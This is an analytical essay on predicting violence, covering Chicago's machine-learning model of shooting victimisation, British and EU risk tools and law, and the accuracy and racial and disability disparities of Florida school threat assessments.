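Gun violence in Chicago may be predictable even though the city's list failed. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It*, used records from the same police department to predict only who would be shot. Leaving out shooters made sense because, in the early 2010s, police made an arrest in under half of Chicago's homicides and fewer than a tenth of its non-fatal shootings. A model trained on arrests would learn to predict whom the police catch. Victim records are more complete because nearly everyone who is shot ends up in a hospital or morgue, and Illinois hospitals must report gunshot wounds.

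The model combines many small decision trees and uses 1,411 facts about each person, including the arrests and injuries of people involved in the same incidents. It covers people with at least one arrest or two reported victimisations in the past 50 months. The researchers trained it on earlier periods and tested it on the 18 months from April 2018, so the outcomes it predicted were not in its training data. During those 18 months, 4,244 people were shot in Chicago.

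| People ranked by predicted risk | Shot within 18 months | Positive predictive value | Share of all victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 500 | 83 | 16.6% | 2.0% |
| Top 4,244 | 486 | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| All 327,181 with a prediction | 2,827 | 0.9% | 67% |

The top 500 were shot at 106 times the citywide rate, which is impressive for such a rare event. But 417 of the 500 were false positives, and the group included only one in 50 victims. A third of victims had too little recent contact with police to receive a prediction.

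Much of this accuracy is possible without complex software. The 4,244 people ranked highest by a linear formula using only ten facts would have included 419 victims, compared with 486 for the full model. A police force or charity could run such a formula in a spreadsheet and explain the result to the people concerned.

#### Accuracy by race

The model's predicted risks closely matched how often Black and white people were shot. It slightly overestimated the risk for Hispanic people with the highest predicted risks. Leaving race out of the model made almost no difference. Because police did not decide who was shot, these results are strong evidence that the model did not simply turn heavier policing of Black residents into inflated predictions.

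Even a calibrated model could rank individuals wrongly, and its errors could fall unequally across groups. The 4,244 people at highest predicted risk were overwhelmingly Black men, and almost none were women. Since nearly nine in ten of them were not shot, most of the false positives must also have been Black men. Some of this disparity follows from a real difference in risk, because Black men made up 71% of all victims, and measures of fairness conflict when base rates differ. A programme that served only this group would miss almost all women who are shot, some of them by partners.

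#### Why the response matters

A list that is wrong about 417 of its 500 names can still be acceptable if it is used only to offer help, such as mentoring or a job. Each person listed by mistake might then take a place in a program that someone else needed, but if police visited everyone on the list, they would intrude on 417 people who were never going to be shot.

Heller and her colleagues calculated how much it would be worth spending on help. They put the social cost of a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million in 2024 dollars, or $191 million for the 83 people who were shot. A service that halved the risk would save about $95.5 million, or $190,900 for each of the 500. It could therefore be worthwhile even if most of its places went to people who would not have been shot. But the calculation depends on the service halving the risk, and few programmes have good evidence of such an effect.

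The researchers oppose using these predictions to direct policing. They had no reliable record of who commits shootings, so they could not show that likely victims are also likely shooters. In READI Chicago, a programme that used a closely related model, community organisations offered the men help they could refuse and did not share information about them with police. Outreach workers also chose participants. The decline in serious violence came from men whom outreach workers had chosen and the model also rated as high-risk, which suggests that the workers and the model used different information.

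### Britain and the European Union

In Britain, Durham Constabulary and researchers at Cambridge built the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) to predict what people in custody would do over the next two years. It sorted them into high risk (a serious offence), moderate risk (a less serious one) and low risk (none). In a test on later data, about 63% of its forecasts were right. People rated moderate risk could join a rehabilitation programme instead of being prosecuted. The designers deliberately made the tool more likely to overestimate danger than to miss it, so someone wrongly rated high risk could lose the chance of rehabilitation, even though the tool was meant to offer help. Critics objected to its use of postcodes, which can penalise people for living in poor areas. Durham stopped using it in 2020.

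The Ministry of Justice has studied whether official data could help predict murder. The campaign group Statewatch revealed the work, originally called the Homicide Prediction Project, in April 2025. The ministry said the project was for research only and used data on people with at least one conviction. Statewatch said the data-sharing agreement also covered people without convictions, including victims, and listed information about mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry had not published accuracy figures when the project came to light, so outsiders could not judge how many people such a model would wrongly flag.

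Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. This would include software that picked out future attackers by their personalities alone. The ban does not apply to systems that help people assess someone's involvement in a crime, such as an attack plot, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

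The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, because systems that also use other evidence can be lawful, although the Act classes them as high-risk and sets extra requirements for them. The ban also covers only AI, and a list that adds up points under rules written by people may not count as AI. Wilson reports that one of the lawyers in the Pasco case called the sheriff's algorithm "a glorified Excel spreadsheet". A European police force could do much of the same harm with a tool too simple for the ban to cover.

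### Why mass shootings are harder to predict

Ordinary gun violence is concentrated among a small number of people, and police records contain signs of who is at risk. Heller and her colleagues found that the victims among the top 4,244 had an average of 2.1 arrests in the previous year, compared with 0.2 for the victims ranked lower. Disputes continue, friends of victims become victims, and some people who survive one shooting are involved in another. Researchers can train a model on thousands of cases in one city and validate it on thousands more within 18 months.

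The Violence Project lists eight mass shootings in the United States in 2021. Most mass shooters die or go to prison after a single attack, so there is no series of attacks from which to predict the next one. A model like Chicago's would not produce a prediction for a teenager with no arrests. Predicting victims would not solve the problem either, because many mass shooters choose victims at random or for what they symbolise, and those victims' histories would not help predict the attack.

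A model that worked as well as Chicago's would identify very few mass shooters. The 500 people ranked highest there were about one in 5,400 residents, and their risk was 106 times the average. The same fraction of America's 260 million adults would be about 48,000 people. If eight adults a year carried out mass shootings, and people in this group were 106 times as likely as the average adult to do so, the group would include one of the shooters about every six years.

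## What happened after school threat assessments

When a team grades a student's threat, it judges what the student will do next, and schools can record whether the team was right. Only seven students in the Virginia trial carried out their threats, too few to test the teams' judgements. Researchers have since collected thousands of cases, mostly from Florida, where the state education department chose CSTAG for all public schools from 2019 to 2023.

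### The Florida cases

*School Threat Assessment in Florida* (Maeng, Cornell and colleagues, 2023) covers 23,135 cases from the 2021–22 school year, drawn from about 3,400 schools in 60 of the state's 67 districts and six specialty schools. About one student in 110 was assessed that year.

Schools reported whether each threat was "not attempted", "attempted but averted" or "carried out". A threat counted as averted if the student physically tried to carry it out but someone stopped them before an assault. It counted as carried out if the student assaulted anyone, however mildly. In later papers, the researchers classed both averted and completed attempts as attacks, so a shove in a corridor or a punch that a teacher blocked qualified.

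| Team's grade | All graded cases | Cases with an outcome | Averted | Carried out | Attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 4,087 (17.8%) | 2,957 | 31 | 64 | 3.2% |
| Transient | 14,684 (64.0%) | 8,667 | 405 | 312 | 8.3% |
| Serious substantive | 3,076 (13.4%) | 2,026 | 326 | 376 | 34.6% |
| Very serious substantive | 1,082 (4.7%) | 695 | 149 | 87 | 34.0% |

Students whose threats were graded "very serious" were no more likely to attack than those whose threats were graded "serious." The grades may still be correct, because they depend on the harm threatened, "very serious" for a killing and "serious" for a fistfight, and not on how likely the student is to act.

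Few of the attacks did serious harm. Schools recorded whether anyone was hurt for about 510 of the 839 threats that students carried out. No one was hurt in 318 of these cases, 159 caused a minor injury such as a bloody nose, and 33 caused a serious one, such as a broken bone or an injury that needed hospital care. Only four of the 33 serious injuries followed a threat that the team had graded very serious. That count may be too low, because schools watch those students most closely and left out the injury details for about half of the very serious threats that students carried out. Even so, these records contain no evidence that the top grade identifies the students who will do the most harm.

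### Other follow-up studies

*Student attacks following a school threat assessment* (Kerere, Cornell and colleagues, 2025) is a later analysis of the Florida cases. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026), by some of the same researchers, covers five states. A smaller study, *Student Attempts of Violence Following a School Threat Assessment* (2024), covers 21 Florida districts in the first full school year of the pandemic.

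| Cases studied | Number | Attacks | Serious injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 2020–21 | 621 | 107 (17%) | 3 |
| Florida, 2021–22, later analysis | 14,126 | 1,533 (10.9%) | 38 |
| Five states | 2,349 | 234 (10%) | 7 |

An older study of 844 cases, which Daviess cites in her review for CNA, found attempts at violence in only 2.5%.

Some of this variation probably comes from differences in which threats schools assess. In 2021–22, one Florida district with at least 10,000 students reported a single case, while several others assessed more than 2% of their students. A school that assesses every angry remark will have a lower attack rate than one that assesses only alarming threats, even if its students are just as violent.

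Schools may also disagree about what counts as an averted attack. Students carried out 177 of the 234 attacks (76%) in the five-state study, but fewer than half in Florida. Florida's teachers may have stepped in sooner, or they may have been more willing to describe a tense moment as an averted attack.

The five-state study also tested whether schools with police officers, security guards or anonymous reporting systems had fewer attacks after an assessment. It found no significant relationship.

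### How often the grades were right

The Florida table is detailed enough to show how accurate the grades were. A substantive grade, whether serious or very serious, counts as a flag.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded substantive | 938 | 1,783 | 2,721 |
| Graded transient or no threat | 812 | 10,812 | 11,624 |
| Total | 1,750 | 12,595 | 14,345 |

The positive predictive value was 34%, so about two-thirds of the students whose threats the teams judged substantive did not attack anyone. The sensitivity was 54%, so nearly half of the attacks came from students whose threats the teams had judged transient or not threats at all. The specificity was 86%. The hypothetical team described earlier, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would have been correct for 91% of the students it flagged as likely to hit someone, compared with 34% for the real teams.

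The later analysis has 219 fewer cases than this table and 217 fewer attacks, which suggests that the researchers removed mainly cases that schools had recorded as attacks. Daviess gives the later attack rates as 30% for very serious threats, 33% for serious ones and 7% for transient ones. Combining these rates with the share of all cases in each category gives a predictive value of about 32% and a sensitivity of about 53%, nearly the same as the table's results. These figures are only estimates because the two samples overlap but are not identical.

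Daviess reads the same research more favourably. She concludes that teams using tested methods grade threats "relatively accurately", and that most students who attempted violence had made threats that were graded substantive, "suggesting high efficacy". That majority was small, at 54%.

Maeng and colleagues call the teams' judgements "highly accurate, but not perfect" because 91.7% of threats graded transient and 96.8% of cases graded no threat led to no attempt. But 87.8% of all cases led to no attempt, so a team that graded cases as transient at random would have been right about 88% of the time. The teams' skill accounts only for the few percentage points above that.

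The teams also do not meet Meehl and Rosen's standard of beating the base rate. Someone who predicted that none of these students would attack would have made 1,750 mistakes. The teams made 2,595 (1,783 false positives and 812 false negatives), though this comparison again treats every mistake as equally bad.

The grades still help predict attacks. A student with a substantive grade was about five times as likely to attack as one with a lower grade. Treating the four grades as a scale, and counting ties as half, gives an area under the curve of about 0.73, close to the 0.70 and 0.74 for the established violence risk tools that psychiatrists and prisons use. School staff reach this level with a few interviews.

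The published odds ratios make the grades look better than this. The 2020–21 study found that the odds of an attempt were 27 times as high for serious threats, and 50 times as high for very serious ones, as for cases graded no threat. In the much larger 2021–22 sample, the ratios fell to 11.8 and 13.0. All four ratios use the easiest comparison, since a false rumour about a student is unlikely to end in an attack. Teams have more trouble telling transient threats from substantive ones, and the Florida table gives a ratio of about 6 for that comparison.

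The five-state study reports odds of an attack about 20 times higher for serious threats than for "nonserious" ones. However, Daviess gives that study's attack rates as 29% for very serious threats, 22% for serious ones and 8% for transient ones. At those rates, the odds are only three to five times higher for serious and very serious threats than for transient ones, so the "nonserious" group may also include cases graded as no threat.

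### When the team's response changes the outcome

All these calculations count a student who did not attack as someone who was never going to, which may be wrong. When a team grades a threat as substantive, it must protect the possible victims and try to settle the conflict. The 1,783 apparent false positives are therefore probably a mixture of misjudged students and prevented assaults, in unknown proportions.

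The true predictive value depends on how many attacks the protection prevented, which Florida's records do not show. If it prevented none, the 938 students who attacked were the only dangerous ones among the 2,721 with substantive grades, and the predictive value was 34%. If it stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have happened, 1,876 of the students were dangerous, and the predictive value was 69%. Sensitivity would also rise from 54% to 70%, provided that nothing the schools did for other students had prevented an attack.

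The response could also make a student more dangerous. If a suspension or a police interview provoked an attack that would not otherwise have happened, the assessment would appear in the records as a correct prediction.

Schools also often helped students whose threats were graded less serious. Across all threat grades, 73% of the Florida students received at least one service. Schools met with or contacted parents in 45% of cases and provided mental health services in a third. This help may have calmed some students whose threats teams wrongly judged transient, so the count of 812 false negatives may be too low.

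Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show threat assessment prevented any violence, because Florida required it in every school, leaving no comparison group. A trial in which half the schools ignored substantive threats would be unethical. Researchers could instead compare the outcomes of similar cases that different teams graded differently.

Such disagreements are probably common. The project's final report by Maeng describes how 1,726 people in an online CSTAG course answered written test cases. In one case, a 16-year-old has posted a photo of himself in a black trench coat, holding a shotgun. He explains that he is a fan of *The Matrix* and is willing to take the photo down and apologise. 72% graded this a transient threat, 14% no threat, 6% serious and 7% very serious. Two respondents picked at random would have agreed only about 55% of the time. Real teams discuss their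 cases and can ask more questions, which should reduce disagreement, but some students would still get a safety evaluation at one school when another school would have settled the matter with the student's apology.

The same exercise suggests that staff agree more when the evidence is specific. When it described credible reports that a student was planning to shoot a classmate and had asked for help getting a gun, 92.5% of them rated the threat very serious.

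### Missing records and schools that judge their own cases

The outcome is missing for 8,770 of the 23,135 Florida cases, or 38%. Eight districts supplied no outcomes. If schools tended to leave the answer blank when nothing had happened, the true attack rate is lower than the recorded one. At the extreme, if none of the missing cases involved an attack, only 23% of threats graded substantive would have been followed by one. If some schools lost track of students, the missing cases could include attacks, and the true accuracy of the grades could be higher or lower than recorded.

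Some of the recorded attacks may have happened before the assessment. Maeng and colleagues suspect that some schools assessed a threat after the fight had ended, recorded it as carried out, and graded it transient because they expected no more trouble. One district accounts for 138 of the 312 transient threats that students carried out. The teams' sensitivity would rise from 54% to 58% if all 138 were mistakes of this kind, and to 68% if every carried-out threat with a transient or no-threat grade was a mistake.

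But the same mistake could make the grades look more accurate than they are. A team that knows a student has already hit someone is more likely to grade the threat substantive, and the form would then wrongly show that the grade predicted the earlier punch.

Schools also supplied both the grade and the outcome, with no outside check. Staff who have graded a student as dangerous will probably watch that student more closely and describe any scuffle as an attempt. They may never hear about a shove by a student whose case they closed after an apology. This would inflate the gap in attack rates between the grades. It could also affect some groups of students more than others. Black students had somewhat higher odds of a recorded attack, but that difference may partly reflect what staff chose to record.

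The form did not set a follow-up period either. A student assessed in September had most of the school year to carry out a threat, while one assessed in May had a few weeks.

Other problems in the data may have made CSTAG look worse than it is. Two large districts, with about 23% of the students in the sample, trained most of their staff only after the year studied. One of them reported far more cases than expected for its size, and the other reported far fewer. Florida has since replaced CSTAG with its own model, which schools began using in 2024, so the accuracy figures may not apply to what its schools do now.

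Cornell took part in the Florida and five-state studies and has a financial interest in CSTAG training. According to Cornell's slides, the company School Threat Assessment Consultants provides that training. Maeng, who led the Florida project, and three of the co-investigators had no financial interest, and an outside advisory board reviewed the work. The researchers also published the full table of grades and outcomes, so readers can check their conclusions.

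A financial interest is more likely to affect how researchers describe results than to affect the counts that schools sent in. Maeng and colleagues advise the state to publicise "these positive findings" to build support for threat assessment, although their table shows that nearly half of the attacks came from students with reassuring threat grades. Daviess's review is not a fully independent check, because both large studies it relies on came from Cornell's group.

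### Attackers whom a team had judged low risk

On 13 December 2013, Karl Pierson, an 18-year-old student, entered Arapahoe High School in Colorado with a shotgun, a machete and homemade bombs, according to the Associated Press's *High school dismissed warning signs before shooting*. He shot Claire Davis, a 17-year-old classmate, and then killed himself. Davis died after eight days on life support, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2016).

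Months earlier, Pierson had loudly threatened to kill his debate coach. The school carried out a threat assessment and rated him a low risk. Westword, a Denver newspaper, reports that the assessors reached this rating only because they ignored key risk factors and didn't gather all the information they needed. They wrote a safety and support plan, but Daviess notes that the school did not follow up on it well enough.

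Davis's parents and the school district agreed to an arbitration meant to bring out the facts. Goodrum and Woodward (2016), in *Report on the Arapahoe High School Shooting*, drew on the sworn testimony and the sheriff's investigation. They found many small errors by individual staff but concluded that the more important failure was in the system, which had "failed catastrophically". Staff had not recorded their concerns in the school's student database, and the school had not trained students and staff to use the state's anonymous tip line, according to a summary by Blueprints. The district had also not carried out an agreement to exchange information with the police. Goodrum and Woodward's findings include the use of untested assessment tools, so the case is not evidence about CSTAG.

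This rating may have looked more reasonable at the time than it does in hindsight. Most students who say they will kill a teacher do not, and a low rating would have been right for nearly all of them. It is fairer to criticize the failure to gather the available information, which would have been a mistake even if Pierson had never hurt anyone. Goodrum and Woodward did not have his mental health records, and his family, friends and private counsellor did not testify, so nobody can be sure what a thorough assessment would have found.

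*BTAM Lessons Learned From Incidents of Violence* (Cook, 2026) describes three other attackers whom assessors had earlier judged not to be a threat to others. At Virginia Tech, the university's team reviewed a student's violent writing without knowing about the stalking complaints against him or his involuntary hospitalisation. He killed 32 people in 2007. At Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland, two outside mental health professionals evaluated a student in 2016 and found that he was not a risk to others at that time. He killed 17 people in 2018.

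In the third case, adults on a field trip heard a student at Taft Union High School in California threaten to shoot other students. The school's team gave him a score of four, when a five would have meant immediate arrest or hospitalisation, and sent him to the school psychologist for a month. Several students and adults reported new concerns over the following months, but the school reassured them that its team had found no violent threat. In early 2013, about a year after the field trip, the student shot and wounded a classmate. A jury later found the school negligent, and an appeal court upheld the verdict in 2022.

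In the Taft case, the false negative did further harm because the school used it to dismiss later warnings. The day before the shooting, the attacker repeatedly told another student not to come to school. That student had reported concerns before and not been taken seriously, and this time told nobody.

Cook recommends a fresh assessment whenever new information arrives. This is sensible because another interview is a small burden compared with the harm of a missed attack. But schools would have to keep files on students they had cleared, most of whom will never attack anyone. Like any case series, these four cases cannot show how often a low rating is wrong, because they leave out students who received the same rating and did not attack anyone.

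### What the figures imply for shootings

Maeng and colleagues caution readers not to interpret the serious threats in their data as threats of a shooting, because most were threats to fight, which are common in schools. The finding that a third of substantive threats led to an attack is therefore mostly about fights. At the 2024 national rate, the 3,400 Florida schools would have a fatal shooting about once every 20 months, so one year of cases is far too little to measure how well teams recognise a future killer.

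The Florida figures can still give a rough upper limit on how often a case rated very serious precedes a fatal shooting. If schools across the country assessed students at Florida's rate, teams would handle about 455,000 cases a year among 50 million students and rate about 21,000 of them very serious. In 2024, 22 schools had a fatal shooting. Even if students whose cases were rated very serious had committed all of these shootings, only about one such case in 1,000 would have preceded one. The true figure must be lower, because adults commit many school shootings and teams never assess some student attackers.

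## Which students are referred, and what follows for them

Florida schools assessed about one student in 110 in 2021–22, but the chance of an assessment varied greatly with race and disability. Gaps between groups can arise when someone refers a student to the threat assessment team, or later, when the school decides whether to suspend, transfer or help the student. Most of the research supporting the fairness of threat assessment is about what happens after referral, but the larger gaps are in referrals themselves.

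### Who gets referred

In the Florida districts that Maeng and colleagues studied, Black students made up 21.2% of enrolment but 36.5% of the students assessed. Schools assessed 1.5% of their Black students, 0.92% of their white students and 0.56% of their Hispanic students, so a Black student was more than 1.5 times as likely as a white student to be assessed.

The gap for disability is wider. In *Referral rates for school threat assessment*, Cornell, Kerere and colleagues (2025) examined 15,301 assessments at 1,221 Florida schools and found that 41% concerned students with disabilities. These students made up 16% of enrolment, according to a conference poster on the same cases by Kerere, Cornell and colleagues (2024), *How frequently do schools conduct threat assessments?* They were therefore assessed at about 3.6 times the rate of other students (41/16 divided by 59/84).

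The table applies this calculation to other groups and places. The Albuquerque figures appear in *The Problems with Threat Assessments in Schools* (2022), a critique from the National Disability Rights Network (NDRN). The Dallas figures come from *School Safety and Threat Assessments* (Hairston and Stafford, 2023), a report for the advocacy group Texas Appleseed.

| Group | Share of enrolment | Share of assessments | Rate relative to all other students |
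|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, 23,135 cases: Black | 21.2% | 36.5% | 2.1 |
| Florida, 23,135 cases: Hispanic | 36.3% | 22.9% | 0.5 |
| Florida, 23,135 cases: special education plan | 14.6% | 33.0% | 2.9 |
| Florida, 15,301 cases: Black | 23% | 33% | 1.6 |
| Florida, 15,301 cases: disability | 16% | 41% | 3.6 |
| Albuquerque: Black | 2.6% | 9.6% | 4.0 |
| Albuquerque: disability | 18% | 56% | 5.8 |
| Dallas, 90 cases: Black | 21% | 31% | 1.7 |

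Dallas assessed so few students that the true Black share could be from about 22% to 41%. Virginia's gaps resemble Florida's. K-12 Dive reports that Virginia schools referred Black students at 1.3 times the rate of white students, and that special education students were about three times as likely as others to make threats.

Researchers do not know how much of these gaps is due to bias. Classmates, parents and teachers can all refer a student, and Maeng and colleagues knew of no study that had tried to separate prejudiced or mistaken referrals from real differences in behaviour. Cornell told The Hechinger Report that students with disabilities face more assessments because they make more threats. *Behavioral threat assessment in nontraditional schools* (Cornell, Kerere and colleagues, 2026) reports more referrals and more serious threats in alternative and exceptional education schools,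 which is consistent with his explanation. Dan Stewart, a lawyer at NDRN, objects that this explanation overlooks why these students make threats. He thinks an aggressive or impulsive student needs help from the special education team instead of a threat assessment.

NDRN cites research finding that Black students are punished more than others but do not misbehave more. *Interventions to Address Racism in Disciplinary Actions in K-12 Schools*, a systematic review, also describes racial gaps in discipline among students who behave the same way. This research makes bias in threat referrals plausible but does not measure it. Poverty is not an obvious explanation either, because students eligible for free or reduced-price meals made up 59% of enrolment in the 1,221 schools but only 37% of assessments. However, some of Florida's records lacked meal status.

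Schools in Florida and Dallas assessed Hispanic students at a lower rate than students overall, although NDRN writes of "Black and Brown" students as one group. Hispanic students may make fewer threats, or people may report a smaller share of the threats they make. If people report a smaller share, schools would be more likely to miss a dangerous student who was Hispanic.

### Suspension, expulsion and police action

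*Behavioral Threat Assessment and Equity in Exclusionary School Discipline* (2025) covers about 19,000 assessed students in 1,700 Florida schools. Black and Hispanic students had slightly higher suspension rates than white students, but the groups did not differ in rates of expulsion or placement change. Students with disabilities and students from low-income families received less exclusionary discipline than other students. Disciplinary outcomes were strongly associated with how serious the team judged the threat to be.

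The same research group studied arrests, charges and incarceration among 18,411 students and found no disparity by race, income or disability. Police took one of these actions in about 1% of cases, as Daviess notes in her review.

The 2023 report by Maeng and colleagues gives odds ratios for the full set of Florida cases, comparing Black and Hispanic students with white students, and students who have a special education plan with those who do not. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no difference.

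| Outcome | Black | Hispanic | Special education plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-school suspension | 1.19 (0.98–1.45) | 1.19 (1.04–1.36) | 0.91 (0.79–1.04) |
| Expulsion | 1.40 (1.08–1.83) | 1.10 (0.79–1.54) | 0.51 (0.33–0.80) |
| Placement change | 1.27 (1.06–1.53) | 1.23 (1.02–1.48) | 0.80 (0.61–1.04) |
| Arrest, charge or incarceration | 0.97 (0.81–1.16) | 1.01 (0.81–1.26) | 0.96 (0.82–1.12) |

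Most of these gaps are small. The adjusted suspension rates were 27.9% for Black students and 24.0% for white students, and the adjusted expulsion rates were 2.0% and 1.3%. The 2023 analysis found significant racial gaps in expulsion and placement change that the 2025 study did not, although both used records from the same year. Whether these two gaps are significant therefore depends partly on the statistical model.

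The adjustment matters most for police action. Without it, police arrested, charged or detained 3.6% of the Black students and 1.8% of the white students. The gap disappears when the model compares students in the same district whose threats had the same grade and who were alike in sex, school level and other respects. But a comparison within districts would not show whether police charge children more readily in districts with many Black students. Adjusting for the threat's grade could also hide bias. If a team graded a Black student's remark as serious and a white student's identical remark as transient, the Black student's harsher punishment would look like the normal response to a serious threat.

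The 1% figure may also understate how common police action was. In the full data, 2.5% of students (571 of 22,694) faced arrest, charges or detention. Two large districts had not yet trained most of their staff. Without them, the 2023 sample is almost the same size as the samples in the two 2025 studies, so the later studies probably left them out. If those studies also defined police action in the same way, at least half of the 571 cases came from the two districts, which had under a fifth of all assessments. Training might have reduced police involvement elsewhere, or the two districts might have relied more on the police for other reasons.

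Smaller studies found no racial disparities. *Racial/ethnic parity in disciplinary consequences using student threat assessment* (Cornell, Maeng and colleagues, 2018) examined suspensions, transfers and legal action for 1,836 students in 779 Virginia schools. Possession of a weapon and a threat graded as serious were the most consistent predictors of these consequences. *Threat Assessment and Disparities in School Discipline* (2023) found similar outcomes by race and special education status in 1,102 Florida cases from 2020–21. Most of the gaps in the table are small enough that samples of this size could easily miss them. For students with disabilities, The Hechinger Report found mixed results in research from Virginia and Colorado. Two analyses found that these students were more likely to be suspended after an assessment, and three found no significant difference.

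### Why equal treatment does not close the gap

Even if schools treated all assessed students alike, the gap in referrals would produce a gap in outcomes. If schools referred students at Florida's rates and then suspended 26% of those assessed, whatever their race, the groups referred more often would also have a larger share of their students suspended.

| | Black students | White students |
|---|---|---|
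| Enrolled | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Assessed | 1,530 | 920 |
| Suspended | 398 | 239 |

A Black student is 1.7 times as likely as a white student to be given a threat assessment and then suspended. A study that looked only at assessed students would miss this disparity, because Black and white students are suspended at the same rate once they have been assessed.

The same applies to false positives. If 88% of assessed students never attempt an attack, as in the Florida records, about 1,350 of the Black students and 810 of the white students would be false positives. If Black students do make more threats, some of this gap would remain even if every referral were fair.

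### The comparison with ordinary discipline

Maeng and colleagues argue that threat assessment compares well with ordinary school discipline. Black students were suspended at 1.04 times the rate of white students among those assessed, and at 1.57 times the rate across all disciplinary incidents in Florida. But the first ratio covers only students who had already been referred, while the second covers everyone enrolled. Multiplying the first by the ratio of Black to white referral rates makes the two comparable.

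| Black rate ÷ white rate | Among assessed students | After assessment, among all students | Ordinary discipline or policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 1.04 | 1.7 | 1.57 |
| Expulsion | 1.58 | 2.6 | 1.60 or 2.4 |
| Police action | 2.0 | 3.3 | 2.7 |

Measured this way, the racial gaps after threat assessment are at least as large as the ordinary ones. Ordinary expulsions have two figures because the project's 2023 report gives 1.60 and its final report, by Maeng, gives 2.4. The final report also compares a ratio of 2.7 for police action with a ratio of 1.0 after threat assessment, but the second ratio is adjusted for threat seriousness and other factors, and is 2.0 without that adjustment.

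This does not mean that threat assessment is less fair than ordinary discipline. Ordinary discipline also starts with someone reporting a student, so a proper comparison would need the racial gap among students already reported. Schools would have suspended some of the assessed students for their threats even without an assessment.

The comparison is more favourable for disability. In 2017–18, Florida schools suspended 21.8% of special education students and 3.4% of others, a ratio of 6.4, according to federal data. Among assessed students, the rates were almost equal, at 27.6% and 28.0%. Special education students were also more likely to be referred, and including that gap raises the ratio to about 3, which is about half the ratio for Florida schools overall.

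### Whether a referral helps the student

A higher referral rate would be less worrying if assessment usually helped students. Maeng and colleagues compare assessment to a court programme that diverts young people from prosecution. The Virginia trial supports this comparison, since students in the trained schools received more counselling and fewer long suspensions. NDRN argues that the process does harm, because a report stays in the student's file whatever the team decides, staff look into the family's private life, and parents may have to miss work or pay for an evaluation.

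Most assessed students in Florida received some service, but closer monitoring counted as one, and only a third received mental health services. *How do schools support students after a behavioral threat assessment?* found that services varied with race and disability as well as with the seriousness of the threat. Miriam Rollin of the National Center for Youth Law told K-12 Dive that many students get "referrals to nowhere" because no services are available. Florida schools reported delivering 96% of recommended services, but supplied this information for only 8,753 students. The school district in Fort Bend, Texas, referred 31 threats to law enforcement, and in 21 of those cases did not also refer the student for counselling, mental health or special education services.

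There is little evidence on how students fare in school after an assessment. Daviess cites a small study in which 83% of assessed students graduated, compared with 75% of students who had been suspended without an assessment and 94% of students generally. Of those who had made serious threats, 76% graduated. She also contrasts a dropout rate of 0.8% among assessed students with 3.2% in the general population. This contrast is probably misleading. According to Maeng and colleagues, Florida's 3.2% covers four years of high school, or about 0.8% a year, and their sample included many children too young to drop out.

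### The disability rights critique

Federal law requires a school to hold a review, called a manifestation determination, before removing a student with a disability for misconduct. If the review finds that the disability caused the behaviour, the school cannot remove the student as a punishment. NDRN argues that threat assessment provides "a functional end run" around these protections. A school can describe the removal as a safety measure, skip the review and keep the student at home without recording a suspension.

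The Hechinger Report describes a 13-year-old in Colorado, AJ, who has a traumatic brain injury and a serious emotional disability. After he got into a fight in a psychiatric hospital in 2020, his school district suspended him while it assessed whether he posed a threat. His mother said the assessment team spoke to her and AJ by video for ten minutes. He spent eight months out of school, and the district maintained that it did not need to hold a review because it was not removing him for a disciplinary violation.

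In Maryland, a district did hold the review for an 18-year-old who had threatened to beat up a school employee. The district found that his disability had caused the outburst, but still barred him from his high school because the threat assessment had concluded that he was dangerous. The Hechinger Report found at least four more cases in Colorado since 2015 in which districts' threat decisions appeared to violate disability law.

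NDRN also says that some teams have become "judge, jury, and executioner", deciding guilt and punishment as well as risk. School staff have told advocates that they do not feel they can disagree with the police officer at the meeting. NDRN thinks proponents should have to prove that the process is unbiased, and in 2022 it complained that most of the research came from a single state.

KFF Health News reported this criticism and the Dallas figures in an article that Chalkbeat republished in February 2025. A third of the students assessed in Dallas (30 of 90) were in special education, but the district's team had no special education representative. Texas law requires these teams to include special education expertise. Texas Appleseed supported the law in 2019 because it hoped threat assessment would replace the prosecution of children who posed no danger.

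The Texas records are too poor to show how typical Dallas is. Only Dallas and Houston, of the 15 districts Texas Appleseed asked, supplied demographic data. Austin reported 12,222 threats to the state and told Texas Appleseed it had none. Across Texas, students in special education accounted for roughly one in five reported threats in a later year, according to Dallas Morning News' *Will Texas lawmakers make school safer this session?*

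Cornell told KFF Health News that NDRN's conclusion "has not been corroborated by scientific studies and is speculative". He told K-12 Dive that the critics rely on a few publicised cases in which schools mistreated students. He also argues that schools must judge threats, so their only choice is between a standard process and acting on fear. On this view, his guidelines are meant to replace practices such as a ten-minute video call.

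His reply is persuasive on prevalence, because a handful of cases cannot show how common the problem is. But the cases are documented. Colorado's education department investigated AJ's complaint, and NDRN describes another student who missed almost a month of school while his mother arranged and paid for an evaluation. In that second case, the state education department found that the district had broken state and federal disability law. In July 2022 the US Department of Education told schools that they could not use threat assessments to get around the law's safeguards.

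The Florida studies do not settle the dispute either. They found that among assessed students, those with special education plans were about half as likely as others to be expelled and no more likely to change placement, which is good evidence against widespread formal removal. But schools supplied the data, on a form with questions about suspensions, expulsions and placement changes but none specifically about students told to stay home until an evaluation was finished. Attendance records from the weeks after each assessment would provide a better test.

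### Higher recorded rates of attack

Kerere and colleagues found somewhat higher odds of an attack after an assessment for several groups, with odds ratios of 1.26 for Black students, 1.20 for Hispanic students, 1.34 for students with special education plans and 1.80 for students receiving free or reduced-price meals. If 10% of a comparison group attacked someone, these ratios would mean that about 12% of the Black or Hispanic students, 13% of those with special education plans and 17% of those receiving the meals did so.

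In the records, a slightly larger share of referred Black students than of referred white students went on to attack someone. This is some evidence against one kind of bias, in which people refer Black students on weaker grounds than white students. If that were happening, we would expect the share to be smaller for Black students.

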